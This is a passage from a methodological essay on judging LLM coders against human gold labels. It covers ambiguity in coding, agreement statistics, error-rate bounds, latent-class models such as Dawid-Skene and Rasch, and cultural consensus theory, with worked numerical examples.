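AI evaluators count every mismatch with the gold standard as a model error. For yes/no labels, they often report precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" labels that are also "yes" in the gold standard, and recall is the share of the gold standard's "yes" items that the model also labeled "yes". The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

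The rule for merging labels can determine whether a model's answer counts as wrong. In *Bridging Human and Machine Perspectives*, Jiang, Corrigan and colleagues searched interviews with artists for meaningful relationships built on a shared interest in the arts. Two researchers each labeled 100 segments, and the gold label was "yes" if either answered "yes". When the two disagreed, a model that answered "no" was therefore counted as wrong, even though one researcher had given the same answer.

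GPT-4o, now an old model, had an average F1 of about 0.83. The published precision and recall imply six missed segments and 12 to 14 false "yes" labels per run. Jiang and colleagues then read the model's explanations and the mismatches, which F1 weights equally. Some were plain errors, such as counting a friendship from a soccer camp, which had nothing to do with the arts. Others were less clear, such as the case of an English teacher who encouraged a student who did not fit in at school to write, and later started a creative writing program. The researchers had seen this as ordinary mentoring, but they accepted that the model had a sound case for calling the relationship meaningful. They also found its reasoning sound for every segment it had missed.

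These concessions are fairly credible because the researchers were deciding against their own labels. But they had read the model's arguments first, and a fluent argument can make a weak label look reasonable.

Meng and colleagues describe a message on which the two human coders disagreed. One thought the participant's pity for Avery was insincere and therefore stigmatizing, and the other thought it was sincere. After discussion they settled on "non-stigmatized", with some unease. With most of the study's prompts, GPT-4 chose the first coder's original label. An evaluator using the agreed label as the gold standard would mark all those answers wrong, and the data would not show that a trained coder had once given the same answer.

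Evaluators still have good reasons to use gold labels. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, points out that without a shared protocol, researchers struggle to compare results across studies, separate the effect of a prompt from that of a model, or track progress. Many coding tasks also have one correct answer. For example, readers will rarely have good grounds to disagree about whether a transcript mentions surgery.

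A fixed standard also makes it harder for evaluators to excuse a model's errors after seeing them. Haman cites an experiment in which seeing an LLM's suggestions changed the labels annotators gave on subjective tasks. Using those labels as the standard can inflate the model's score.

Scoring against a single gold label may put a perfect score out of reach. Suppose two labels are defensible for 10% of items, and the gold label is effectively picked at random from the two. A coder who always chose a defensible label would still be marked wrong on about 5% of all items. A two-point gap between models near that ceiling might reflect only which model happened to match the gold labels on the ambiguous items.

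### Two benchmarks from 2026

Marston and colleagues tested 46 configurations of 20 models on 150 synthetic interviews with refugees. Each speaker answered a question about needs that aid had not met, and the coders chose the primary need from nine categories. Two experienced human coders worked independently and disagreed on eight transcripts (5.3%), for an alpha of 0.938. A lead researcher read their reasons and decided the final code for those eight. A model that agreed with an overruled coder on all eight would lose 5.3 percentage points of accuracy.

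In April 2026, each model coded every transcript seven times, and its most common answer became its final label. Of the 46 configurations, 32 reached an alpha of at least 0.80 against the gold labels, six fell in the tentative range, and eight were lower. Turning on a model's reasoning mode often raised its alpha a lot, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from 0.651 to 0.838. The better models gave nearly the same answers in all seven runs, so their remaining errors were mostly systematic, and more runs would not have averaged them out.

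Marston and colleagues also graded the mismatches, a step that gold-label scoring normally leaves out. Before any model was tested, the human coders had rated how relevant every other category was to each transcript. A mismatch could therefore be graded "Relevant" (an important secondary need), "Mentioned" (a topic that the speaker did not present as a need) or "Incorrect" (absent from the transcript).

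| Model | Alpha | Matched gold label | Relevant | Mentioned | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.922 | 92.6% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.899 | 90.7% | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.876 | 86.3% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.853 | 87.4% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini had a higher alpha than Claude Opus 4.6, but it named a need that was absent from the transcript about five times as often as Opus did. Nearly all of Opus's mismatches were real needs that the human coders had ranked second. An aid agency might well prefer Opus because of this difference in errors, which alpha does not measure.

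An answer graded "Relevant" may be either a defensible reading or a mistake. Under the codebook, a refugee who is denied medical care because of discrimination belongs under "inclusivity", not "medical treatment". Six of the 14 models that Marston and colleagues examined closely tended to make the understandable mistake of coding the denied service instead. In other transcripts, two needs may be so close in importance that either label is defensible, and the human coders said that some transcripts required subjective judgment. The coders had rated the alternatives in advance, however, so nobody could make up a justification for a model's answer afterwards.

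Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the synthetic transcripts, which may have given it an advantage. KoboToolbox, which ran the study, also develops AI coding tools.

Haman's benchmark, ContentBench, removes doubtful items. Its first dataset has 1,000 synthetic social media posts about academic research, to be coded as genuine praise, genuine critique, sarcastic critique, a neutral query or a procedural statement. Haman included a post only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label, and then checked all 1,000 labels himself. Half of the dataset is balanced across the five categories, and for that half the three models agreed on 500 of 518 candidate posts. The other half contains only sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo had misclassified.

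Haman tested 59 low-cost models in September 2025. The best matched 99.8% of the labels, while GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 79.6% on the balanced half. Sarcasm caused most of the errors. One post praised a mindfulness trial for raising scores by 0.8 points on a 100-point test, with a p-value of 0.049, and called this the kind of robust impact the field needs. Only 11 models detected the sarcasm, and the rest classified the post as genuine praise.

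Because Haman discarded posts that divided the three strongest models, a mismatch on the remaining posts is probably a model error rather than a second defensible reading. For the same reason, a score of 99.8% is weak evidence of how a model would code borderline posts, as Haman acknowledges. The filter also can't catch a misreading that all three models share. Haman's own check might, but he saw the models' labels first and could have been influenced by them. The four highest-scoring models were all from Google, as was one of the three that set the labels, so a style shared among Google's models may have raised their scores slightly.

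### When the codebook lacks a category

Sometimes neither coder can give a good answer because the codebook has no category that fits. Models may make this problem harder to see. None of the 14 models that Marston and colleagues examined closely was consistently good at using "Other" for needs outside the listed categories. The models tended to pick the nearest category instead.

Meng and colleagues deliberately looked for missing categories. They ran GPT-4 with 23 prompts on 4,145 messages and picked out the 273 for which the human label differed from all 23 answers. Three researchers reviewed each one independently and then discussed it. They attributed 51 disagreements to human error and 41 to model error. The other 181, about two thirds, suggested that the codebook needed a new code.

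One participant said Avery's outburst at a party would make them more embarrassed than angry, and that they would ask the other guests for sympathy. The human coders had labeled this response as stigmatizing anger. The model labeled it as a lack of pity under eleven prompts and as no stigma under ten. The researchers rejected all three labels and created a new category for embarrassment. They added 11 other categories in the same way, including apathy and paternalism.

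If an evaluator had treated the human labels as the gold standard, all 273 disagreements would have counted as model errors, although the researchers blamed the model alone for only 15% of them. That percentage does not apply to human-model disagreements in general, because the researchers had set aside every message on which at least one of the 23 prompts matched the human label. They assumed that poor prompts explained the other answers to those messages, but some of the messages may have been ambiguous, with different prompts leading the model to different defensible readings.

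The new categories also need testing. Krippendorff advises ignoring any codes that coders invent, except as suggestions for improving the instructions before the next round. By that standard, "embarrassment" remains only a promising suggestion until independent coders can apply it to new messages and agree.

The reviewers could decide that the human was wrong, that the model was wrong, or that both were wrong because the codebook lacked a code. They had no option for a message that supported both labels, so some of the 181 apparent gaps in the codebook may have been messages with two defensible readings.

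## Can an agreement statistic tell an error from another defensible reading?

With only two coders, no agreement statistic can distinguish an error from another defensible reading. In the balanced table for the patient interviews, a human and a model agree on 80 of 100 passages, and kappa is 0.60. Suppose both are right about those 80. The 20 disagreements still have at least three possible explanations.

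| The 20 discordant passages | Model errors | Human errors | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misapplied the codebook every time | 20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| The human misapplied the codebook every time | 0 | 20 | 0.60 |
| The codebook supports both labels every time | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

The model's error rate is 20% if it misapplied the codebook and zero otherwise. But the coders' labels are the same under all three explanations, so kappa, alpha and AC1 are too. A new coefficient couldn't distinguish the explanations either, because the counts don't show which labels the text supports. Coding more passages would narrow the confidence interval, but all three explanations would still fit the data.

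A mixture is more likely than any of these extremes. The model might be wrong about nine passages and the human about four, with both labels defensible for the other seven. An evaluator who treats the human labels as correct and reports 80% accuracy has assumed that the model was wrong in every disagreement.

### What agreement can hide

The coders may also have made errors on the 80 passages where they agree. A mistake they share counts as agreement and raises kappa.

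Suppose the human is right about all 100 passages and the model is wrong about 20. The research team then adds bad rules to the codebook, and the human starts making the same mistakes as the model on ten of those 20, with five wrongly coded "yes" and five wrongly coded "no". Agreement rises from 80% to 90%, kappa rises from 0.60 to 0.80, and alpha just reaches Krippendorff's standard of 0.80, even though the model is no better and the human is worse.

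Researchers who review only the disputed labels will miss such errors. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined the texts on which two models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, had disagreed with human annotators. The annotators were wrong in 10 of o3-mini's 35 mismatches and 13 of GPT-4o's 31. But the study did not check the texts on which models and annotators agreed, and any shared mistakes there would also count as model errors. *WordNet-feelings* (2018), a project that sorted word senses by the feelings they describe, did check some agreed labels. Its annotators relabeled every word sense that two people had agreed was not a feeling, because chance agreement was especially likely in that category.

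The danger of shared errors is greater when both coders are models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model matched the reference choice 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, compared with 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

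Both of these studies count any departure from a single reference answer as an error, so some of the shared errors may be shared readings. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) gives the example of an item for which 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% a third. Scoring against a single answer penalizes a model as much for choosing the 30% label as for choosing the 10% one.

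Matching labels can also rest on different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to judge 500 moral scenarios. In one, someone refuses to pay cash at a toll booth "because I stole this car". Every person and every model rejected this excuse, but two of the three people classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. The other excuses showed the same difference. People's most common classification was "irrelevant" (38%), while the frontier models' was "morally wrong" (57%). Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each had a kappa of about 0.85 with the human majority across all the scenarios.

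People's reasons also vary a good deal. When annotators named the moral principles behind their judgments of excuses, the overlap between a person and a model was 0.24, on a scale where 1 means identical choices. Between two people it was only slightly higher, at 0.27. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, compared the explanations people gave when judging whether one sentence follows from another. In one dataset, agreement on the type of reasoning was 0.62 when four annotators all chose the same label and 0.60 when they split two against two. In another, the figures were 0.76 and 0.56.

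A model and a human coder who agree for different reasons can disagree on new texts. A model that codes distrust whenever a patient complains about a doctor may match the human on one set of interviews, then mislabel another in which patients complain about doctors they trust.

### How disagreement limits the error rate

A researcher can use the disagreement rate to bound the model's error rate, given separate evidence of how often the human is wrong. Let *d* be the share of texts on which the human and the model disagree, *h* the human's error rate and *m* the model's. Assume for now that each text has one right label.

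- When the coders disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The two error rates must therefore add up to at least *d*, so *m* ≥ *d* − *h*.
- When they agree, they are both right or both wrong. One coder can be wrong alone only where they disagree, so the two error rates can differ by at most *d*. This gives *m* ≤ *d* + *h* and *m* ≥ *h* − *d*.

Together, these limits are

|*d* − *h*| ≤ *m* ≤ *d* + *h*

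If *d* is 0.20 and *h* is 0.05, the model's error rate is between 0.15 and 0.25. In a sample of 100 passages, the human has made five mistakes and disagrees with the model on 20 passages, but the table doesn't show where the five mistakes are. If they are all among the 20 disputed passages, the model is right about those five and wrong about the other 15. If they are all among the 80 agreed passages, the model has made the same five mistakes and is also wrong about all 20 disputed passages.

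A researcher can get a single figure by adding assumptions about the human's mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for this. Let *r* be the share of the model's answers that the human marks as correct, *s* the probability that the human accepts a correct answer, and *f* the probability that the human accepts a wrong one. Then

model accuracy = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

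In the example, *r* is 0.80 if a matching label counts as acceptance. If the human errs on 5% of passages whether or not the model is right, *s* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.05. The model's accuracy is then 0.75/0.90, or 0.83, and its error rate is 0.17. But if the model shares all five of the human's mistakes, the human accepts all 75 correct answers and five of the 25 wrong ones, so *s* is 1, *f* is 0.20 and accuracy is 0.75. The formula works in both cases, but the researcher can't get *s* and *f* from the table.

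Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, reanalyzed a study in which a rapid COVID-19 test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections. The study had compared the rapid test with PCR, which also misses some infections. Assuming that PCR misses 10% of infections and never gives a false positive, Obradović estimated that the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9%. The estimate reaches 23.9% if the rapid test also missed every infection that PCR missed (0.9 × 15.4% + 10%).

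Obradović considers shared errors plausible when two tests use the same kind of sample, such as a nasal swab. Similarly, a human and a model that read the same transcript may make the same mistake, for example if the transcriber left out the word "not".

Now suppose that a text can have several defensible labels, none of which counts as an error. Coders who give the same label are still both right or both wrong, so the upper limit on *m* is still *d* + *h*. But a disagreement no longer proves that anyone is wrong, so the model's error rate can be lower than *d* − *h*. The remaining limits are

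max(0, *h* − *d*) ≤ *m* ≤ *d* + *h*

For the example, the range is now 0 to 0.25. With *d* fixed at 0.20, the limits depend on the human's error rate as follows:

| Human error rate | Model error rate, one right label per text | Model error rate, several labels may be defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 to 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0 to 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.40 |

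Even if the human coder never makes a mistake, the model's error rate could be anywhere from zero to 20%. To raise the lower limit, the researcher needs to know something about the disputed texts. If at most eight of the 20 disputed texts support both labels, then at least 12 were mislabeled by either the human or the model. The human made no more than five of those errors, so the model made at least seven.

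High agreement with a good coder is therefore better evidence of the model's error rate than low agreement. If the model and the human disagree on 3% of texts and the human is wrong on 2%, the model is wrong on at most 5%, however many labels are defensible. If they disagree on 40%, the model may have made many errors or none.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Two experts who disagree on a test can't both have perfect scores, but if they agree on every answer, any score is still possible. This argument assumes that each question has one right answer and that we know nothing about either expert's accuracy. Agreement becomes informative when there is good evidence that the human is rarely wrong, and disagreement tells us less when a second label is also defensible.

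### What the full table adds

These limits depend only on how often the coders disagree. A confusion table, which counts every combination of the two coders' labels, also shows which labels they disagree about. Suppose the human's label is "no" and the model's is "yes" in all 20 disagreements.

| | Model: yes | Model: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: yes | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Human: no | 20 | 40 | 60 |
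| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When all 20 disagreements go the same way, kappa is 0.62, hardly different from the 0.60 for an even split, and alpha is still 0.60. But if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the chance of this happening would be about one in 500,000, so the coders almost certainly differ in a consistent way.

The table does not show why the model codes "yes" more often than the human. The model may be coding every complaint as distrust, which the codebook forbids, or counting slight reluctance as doubt, which the codebook arguably allows. The human may also be overusing "no". Saying that the model overuses "yes" assumes that the human's rate is correct.

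In *The Culture Within* (2026), two LLM judges, one based on Gemma and the other on Qwen, decided whether responses were aligned with a documented cultural norm. Human annotators did the same without seeing the judges' labels. The kappas were 0.72 and 0.73, which most researchers would accept. But the judges were stricter than the annotators in about 86% of the disagreements. The annotators labeled 59% of the responses as aligned, while the judges labeled about 49% as aligned.

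The judges may have missed alignment, or they may have interpreted a vague term more strictly. On 20 responses that three annotators labeled, each judge agreed with the majority 90% of the time, slightly more often than with annotators in general. Some of the disagreements may therefore have come from individual annotators, but 20 responses are too few to be sure.

Judges can also notice the same attributes of a response and weigh them differently. *JudgeProfile* (2026) looks for this by measuring how often two LLM judges agree about a response's attributes, separately for cases where they reach the same verdict and cases where they reach opposite ones. If they agree about the attributes but not the verdict, they may differ mainly in how they weigh those attributes.

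Human coders have their own leanings. In one dataset that Hong and colleagues studied, four people labeled the same sentence pairs. One chose "neutral" 44% of the time, and another chose it nearly 60% of the time. Those percentages do not show which of the two, if either, applied the label correctly.

### Why patterned disagreement does more harm than noise

Researchers often train and test classifiers on coded texts, and a pattern in the coders' mistakes can then do more damage than random mistakes at the same kappa. Reidsma and Carletta showed this in a simulation. They corrupted the known true labels of 3,000 simulated items to imitate a coder's mistakes, then trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items and tested it on the other 1,000. They scored the test against both the corrupted labels, which are all that a real evaluator would have, and the true ones.

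When the mistakes were random, the network scored better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, because it often predicted the true label where the test label was wrong. When the simulated coder overused the rarest of the five labels, the network learned the same bias, and at low kappas it scored better against the corrupted labels. This happened below a kappa of about 0.55 even when the items' features very strongly predicted the true label, and it also happened at higher kappas when the features were weaker predictors. A classifier can therefore look worse than it is on one dataset and better than it is on another with the same kappa.

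Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, found a similar difference with a modern text classifier. Trained on the original labels, it answered 86.9% of test items correctly. Replacing about a fifth of the training labels with random wrong ones lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Replacing the same share with the wrong answer that the classifier was already most likely to give lowered it by 7.4 points.

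Each of these effects comes from a single training run on synthetic data. Khan and Misri also used the test items to find the most tempting wrong answers, which may have exaggerated the gap. They could see the damage only because they left the test labels uncorrupted.

A defensible reading can affect a classifier the same way a bias can. If a coder always treats irony as distrust, the classifier will probably learn to do the same, whether or not the codebook allows it.

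Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns in disagreement by taking only the disputed items and testing whether one coder's label predicts the other's. For example, one coder might label rhetorical questions as yes/no questions while the other labels both correctly, and the test should detect this if it happens often enough. The test is no use when there are only two labels, because when coders disagree and one answers "yes", the other must have answered "no".

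A pattern in the model's disagreements with the gold labels may be a bias or a defensible reading. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) proposes giving the model's instructions to two more people with relevant expertise who had no part in setting the gold labels. It uses their systematic departures from those labels to estimate how much of the model's error comes from ambiguity in the task. If they also tend to answer "yes" where the gold label is "no", as the model does, the model's reading becomes more plausible, although a badly worded rule could have misled both them and the model.

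## Can statistical models of several coders separate the two?

Two coders' labels can't show which of them, if either, made a mistake. With a third coder, a researcher can estimate how accurate each one is without knowing any of the right answers. But the usual method assumes that every text has exactly one right answer, so it can't show whether some texts have two.

### One true label and independent errors

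Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised the method for patient records, where many entries contain errors and nobody may know the true values. Their model gives each text a hidden true label, *Y*. It also gives each coder a set of error rates: how often that coder enters each label when the true one is "yes", and how often when it is "no". Given the true label, the answers of three coders (*x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃) are independent:

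P(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ | *Y*) = P(*x*₁ | *Y*) × P(*x*₂ | *Y*) × P(*x*₃ | *Y*)

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that this requires two conditions. First, a coder's answer may depend on the text only through its true label. For example, a coder must be no more likely to miscode "I suppose the doctor knows best" than "I don't trust my doctor" if both express distrust. Second, one coder's error on a passage must not make another coder more likely to get it wrong.

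To fit the model, a researcher starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority label for each text, and estimates each coder's error rates as if that guess were right. The researcher then uses those error rates to calculate new probabilities for the true labels, giving more weight to coders who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) says the model simplifies reality but has been widely used in crowdsourcing. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it for researchers who use several LLMs as coders and suspect each has its own bias.

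The simplest case needs no computer. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, and each coder has a single accuracy *p* that is the same for both labels. Two coders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is *a* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Rearranging gives

2*a* − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)

Suppose two humans and an LLM code the patient interviews. The humans agree with each other on 82% of passages, and each agrees with the LLM on 74%. Since both humans agree equally often with the LLM, they must be equally accurate. For the two humans, 2*a* − 1 is 0.64, so 2*p* − 1 is the square root of that, 0.8, for each, and each is right 90% of the time. For a human and the LLM, 2*a* − 1 is 0.48. Dividing by the human's 0.8 gives 0.6 for the LLM, so it is right 80% of the time.

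Accuracies of 10%, 10% and 20% would fit equally well, because the equation holds both for three good coders and for three who nearly always choose the wrong label. Researchers rule this out by assuming that coders do better than chance. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) builds that assumption into its version of the model by favoring error rates that make the coders accurate. It had only two LLM coders, too few to determine the error rates from their labels alone, and took its starting values from 400 human labels. Its estimates therefore depend partly on the human labels being right.

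When the independence assumption fails, the estimates of coders' accuracy can be badly wrong. Suppose the coders are one human, who is right 90% of the time, and two LLMs that are each right 80% of the time but always give the same answer. The LLMs agree with each other on 100% of passages, and each agrees with the human on 74%. From those figures, the equation gives an accuracy of 100% for the LLMs and 74% for the human. Real LLMs are not identical, but Hossain and colleagues found that three leading ones made the same error far more often than independent judges would.

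### The same labels with no errors at all

Suppose instead that the two humans and the LLM never make a mistake. About 60.2% of the passages support only one label, and all three coders choose it. The other 39.8% support two labels because the transcript doesn't record the speaker's tone. For example, "He's a genius, that doctor" may be praise or sarcasm.

On these passages the LLM always chooses the literal reading (B), while each human independently chooses the non-literal reading (A) with probability 0.654. The literal reading means "yes, distrust" in half of these passages and "no" in the other half. The passages that support only one label are also evenly split between "yes" and "no".

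| Who disagrees | One right label, some errors | Two readings, no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.648 + 0.002 = 0.65 | 0.602 + 0.398 × 0.346² = 0.65 |
| Only the first human | 0.072 + 0.018 = 0.09 | 0.398 × 0.346 × 0.654 = 0.09 |
| Only the second human | 0.072 + 0.018 = 0.09 | 0.398 × 0.654 × 0.346 = 0.09 |
| Only the LLM | 0.162 + 0.008 = 0.17 | 0.398 × 0.654² = 0.17 |

In the middle column, the larger number in each sum is the share of passages where the majority is right. For example, the LLM is wrong and both humans are right on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162 of passages.

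Each row also splits evenly between "yes" and "no" in both columns, so each of the eight combinations of labels has the same frequency under both explanations. No statistic that uses only the labels can distinguish the explanations, even with a million passages. Either way, fitting the Dawid-Skene model will give a 20% error rate for the LLM and, on each passage where the LLM disagrees with both humans, a 95% probability (0.162/0.17) that the LLM is wrong. If the passages support two readings, the LLM is wrong on none of them, and the 20% error rate comes from the Dawid-Skene model's assumption that each passage has one right label.

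Adding a third human who behaves like the other two would expose this particular counterexample. All three humans would oppose the LLM on 14.7% of passages if each text had one right label, but on 11.1% if there were two readings. A researcher with 1,000 passages would very likely notice the difference. Three coders are too few to test the full Dawid-Skene model when there are two labels. The model then has seven unknowns (how common "yes" is, plus two error rates for each coder), and three coders' labels provide only seven independent frequencies, which leaves none to check the fit.

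Adding coders still can't prove that the departures are errors. Renaming the Dawid-Skene model's "true label" the "more obvious reading", and each "error" a choice of the less obvious one, doesn't change how well the model fits. But every passage on which any coder departs from the obvious reading must then support a second one. If 20 coders each choose the obvious reading 90% of the time, about 88% of passages would have to support two readings. That would be absurd for a code such as "mentions surgery", but might be believable for sarcasm.

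One extension, GLAD, allows some texts to be harder than others. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* explains, the chance that a coder labels a text correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−αβ))

where α is the coder's ability and β is how easy the text is. If β is zero, even an excellent coder is right only half the time. A passage that divides good coders evenly will therefore look extremely difficult. It may be, or it may be easy to read in two ways, but GLAD still assigns it one true label.

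### Strict coders and leftover disagreement

Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, have long dealt with examiners who mark the same essay differently. Their methods mostly apply to scores on a scale, such as coders' ratings from 1 to 5 of how much distrust each passage expresses.

Generalizability theory splits the variation in such ratings by source. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) contrasts this with classical test theory, which puts every source of error into a single term, and applies it to human and LLM scores on the AP Chinese exam. For the patient interviews, a simple version is

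rating = average + text effect + coder effect + text-by-coder effect + passing error

The text effect is how much distrust the coders as a group find in a passage. The coder effect is one person's tendency to rate everything high or low. The text-by-coder effect is how far a coder consistently rates a particular passage above or below what the other two effects predict, for example because that coder hears irony in it. Passing error is the part of a rating that would change if the coder rated the passage again.

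Let the variances of these four effects be 0.60, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. If *n* coders each rate every passage once, there are two ways to express reliability:

relative = 0.60 / [0.60 + (0.20 + 0.10)/*n*]

absolute = 0.60 / [0.60 + (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10)/*n*]

Relative reliability matters when the researcher only wants to rank the passages, since a coder who rates everything one point too high doesn't change the order. If the researcher reports the ratings themselves, absolute reliability matters. With one coder, relative reliability is 0.67 and absolute reliability is 0.60. With four coders, they rise to 0.89 and 0.86.

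The researcher has to decide which sources of variation to sample. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for instance, treats both the LLM and the prompt as sources, with three kinds of prompt representing the many that people commonly use. A misreading shared by every model and prompt in the sample will not show up as error, because it doesn't vary.

Generalizability theory also counts any departure from the average coder as error. If most coders take "I suppose the doctor knows best" at face value, a coder who hears irony adds to the error variance, however good the case for irony is. Averaging four coders raises reliability partly by giving the ironic reading less weight.

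The many-facet Rasch model estimates how strict each individual coder is. Linacre introduced it in 1989, and *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes it as one of the most widely used models of its kind. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), people and LLMs rate summaries from 1 to 5 on several dimensions, and the model for two neighboring scores, *c* and *c* + 1, is

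log [P(*c* + 1) / P(*c*)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is how hard it is to score well on that dimension, and τ is how hard it is to move up from *c* to the next score. Suppose θ is 1 and both δ and τ are 0. A strict rater (ρ = 0.5) who gives one of these two scores has a 62% chance of giving the higher one. For a lenient rater (ρ = −0.5), the chance is 82%.

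Differences in severity can explain a one-sided pattern, such as an LLM answering "yes" in all 20 of its disagreements with a human. But severity only compares raters with one another. *Rating the Raters* (2026) placed LLMs on a hate-speech scale that human ratings had already fixed, and found that all of them were less severe than the median human, which in that model means they gave higher ratings to the same comment. This could be because the LLMs saw too much hate in the comments or because the typical human saw too little. If a codebook leaves the threshold for distrust vague, a lenient coder and a strict one may both be applying it properly.

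After the statistical model accounts for quality, severity and difficulty, the residuals are the remaining gaps between the actual ratings and the predicted ones. A large residual might come from an LLM that usually sees more distrust than the humans do but rates one sarcastic passage far lower. Passages with large residuals are worth rereading. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) found that human raters' scoring patterns fluctuated more between scenarios on one of its two tasks than on the other, and suggests that human scoring is more sensitive to context when a task demands interpretation. The fluctuation could also come from raters applying the scoring rules less consistently.

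The basic Rasch model assumes that all raters are equally consistent, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* describes as potentially unrealistic. Later versions relax this assumption. Fitting humans and LLMs together also assumes that each text has a single θ, so a text that most humans rate high and most LLMs rate low will produce large residuals. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fits the two groups separately, so a summary can have one quality estimate from human ratings and another from LLM ratings.

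### Coding the same texts twice

If each coder rates a passage only once, a coder's stable difference from the others on that passage looks the same as a one-off error. Having the same coders rate the passages again can separate the two.

Suppose a human and an LLM disagree on 200 of 1,000 passages. A month later they code the passages again. The LLM repeats all its labels, and the human repeats 905 of hers. If her slips are equally likely on every passage and in both rounds, the share *r* of labels that she repeats depends on her slip rate *e*:

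2*r* − 1 = (1 − 2*e*)²

With *r* = 0.905, her slip rate is 5%. The agreement between her settled labels and the LLM's, *a*ₛ, then follows from the observed agreement of 0.80:

2*a*ₛ − 1 = (2 × 0.80 − 1) / (1 − 2*e*) = 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67

So *a*ₛ is about 0.83, and the two coders' settled judgments differ on about 167 passages, not 200. Her slips created about 42 disagreements in the first round and hid about eight others.

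The second round doesn't show whether the 167 differences are misreadings or defensible readings, because a consistent coder would repeat either one. Perfect repetition is also less impressive from an LLM than from a person, because researchers can often choose settings that make an LLM give nearly the same answers each time.

A coder can also change an answer without having made a mistake. Mueller and Veinott (2008), in *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, distinguish questions such as "Do you want to eat pancakes for breakfast?", which the same person may answer differently tomorrow, from questions such as "Are you a Democrat or Republican?" They imagine a group of 18 Catholics and two Lutherans. That the group is 90% Catholic doesn't mean each member is 90% Catholic. Similarly, if 65% of labels on ambiguous passages reflect the ironic reading, every coder may be wavering, or each may have a firm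 view of each passage.

Having the humans code the same items again can show whether their labels are stable, but not whether they differ because of error or interpretation. In the no-error example, each human would repeat 82% of labels if they made a fresh choice each time and 100% if their choices were settled. In the example with one right label, each would also repeat 82% if they made fresh errors and 100% if they repeated their old ones.

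Comparing coders' consistency with their agreement with others provides a little more evidence. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) describes how the anthropologist James Boster asked Aguaruna informants to name the kinds of manioc growing in gardens. Those who agreed most with the others were also the most consistent when retested, and Boster took this as evidence that agreement reflected knowledge. A coder who repeats nearly all of her own labels but often differs from her colleagues doesn't fit that pattern. She is unlikely to be careless, but she may be interpreting the material differently or repeating a mistake she believes is correct.

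### Finding the answer key from the answers

Romney and colleagues built cultural consensus theory on the idea that knowledgeable people agree. An anthropologist who asks villagers which diseases are contagious wants to know what they believe, and has no answer key. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) compares the task to working out the answer key to a test while grading the people who took it.

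The theory makes three assumptions: one answer key applies to everyone, people answer independently given that key, and all the questions are equally difficult. Each person *i* knows a share *D*ᵢ of the answers, called their competence, and guesses the rest. With *L* possible answers to each question, the chance that persons *i* and *j* give the same answer is

*D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/*L*

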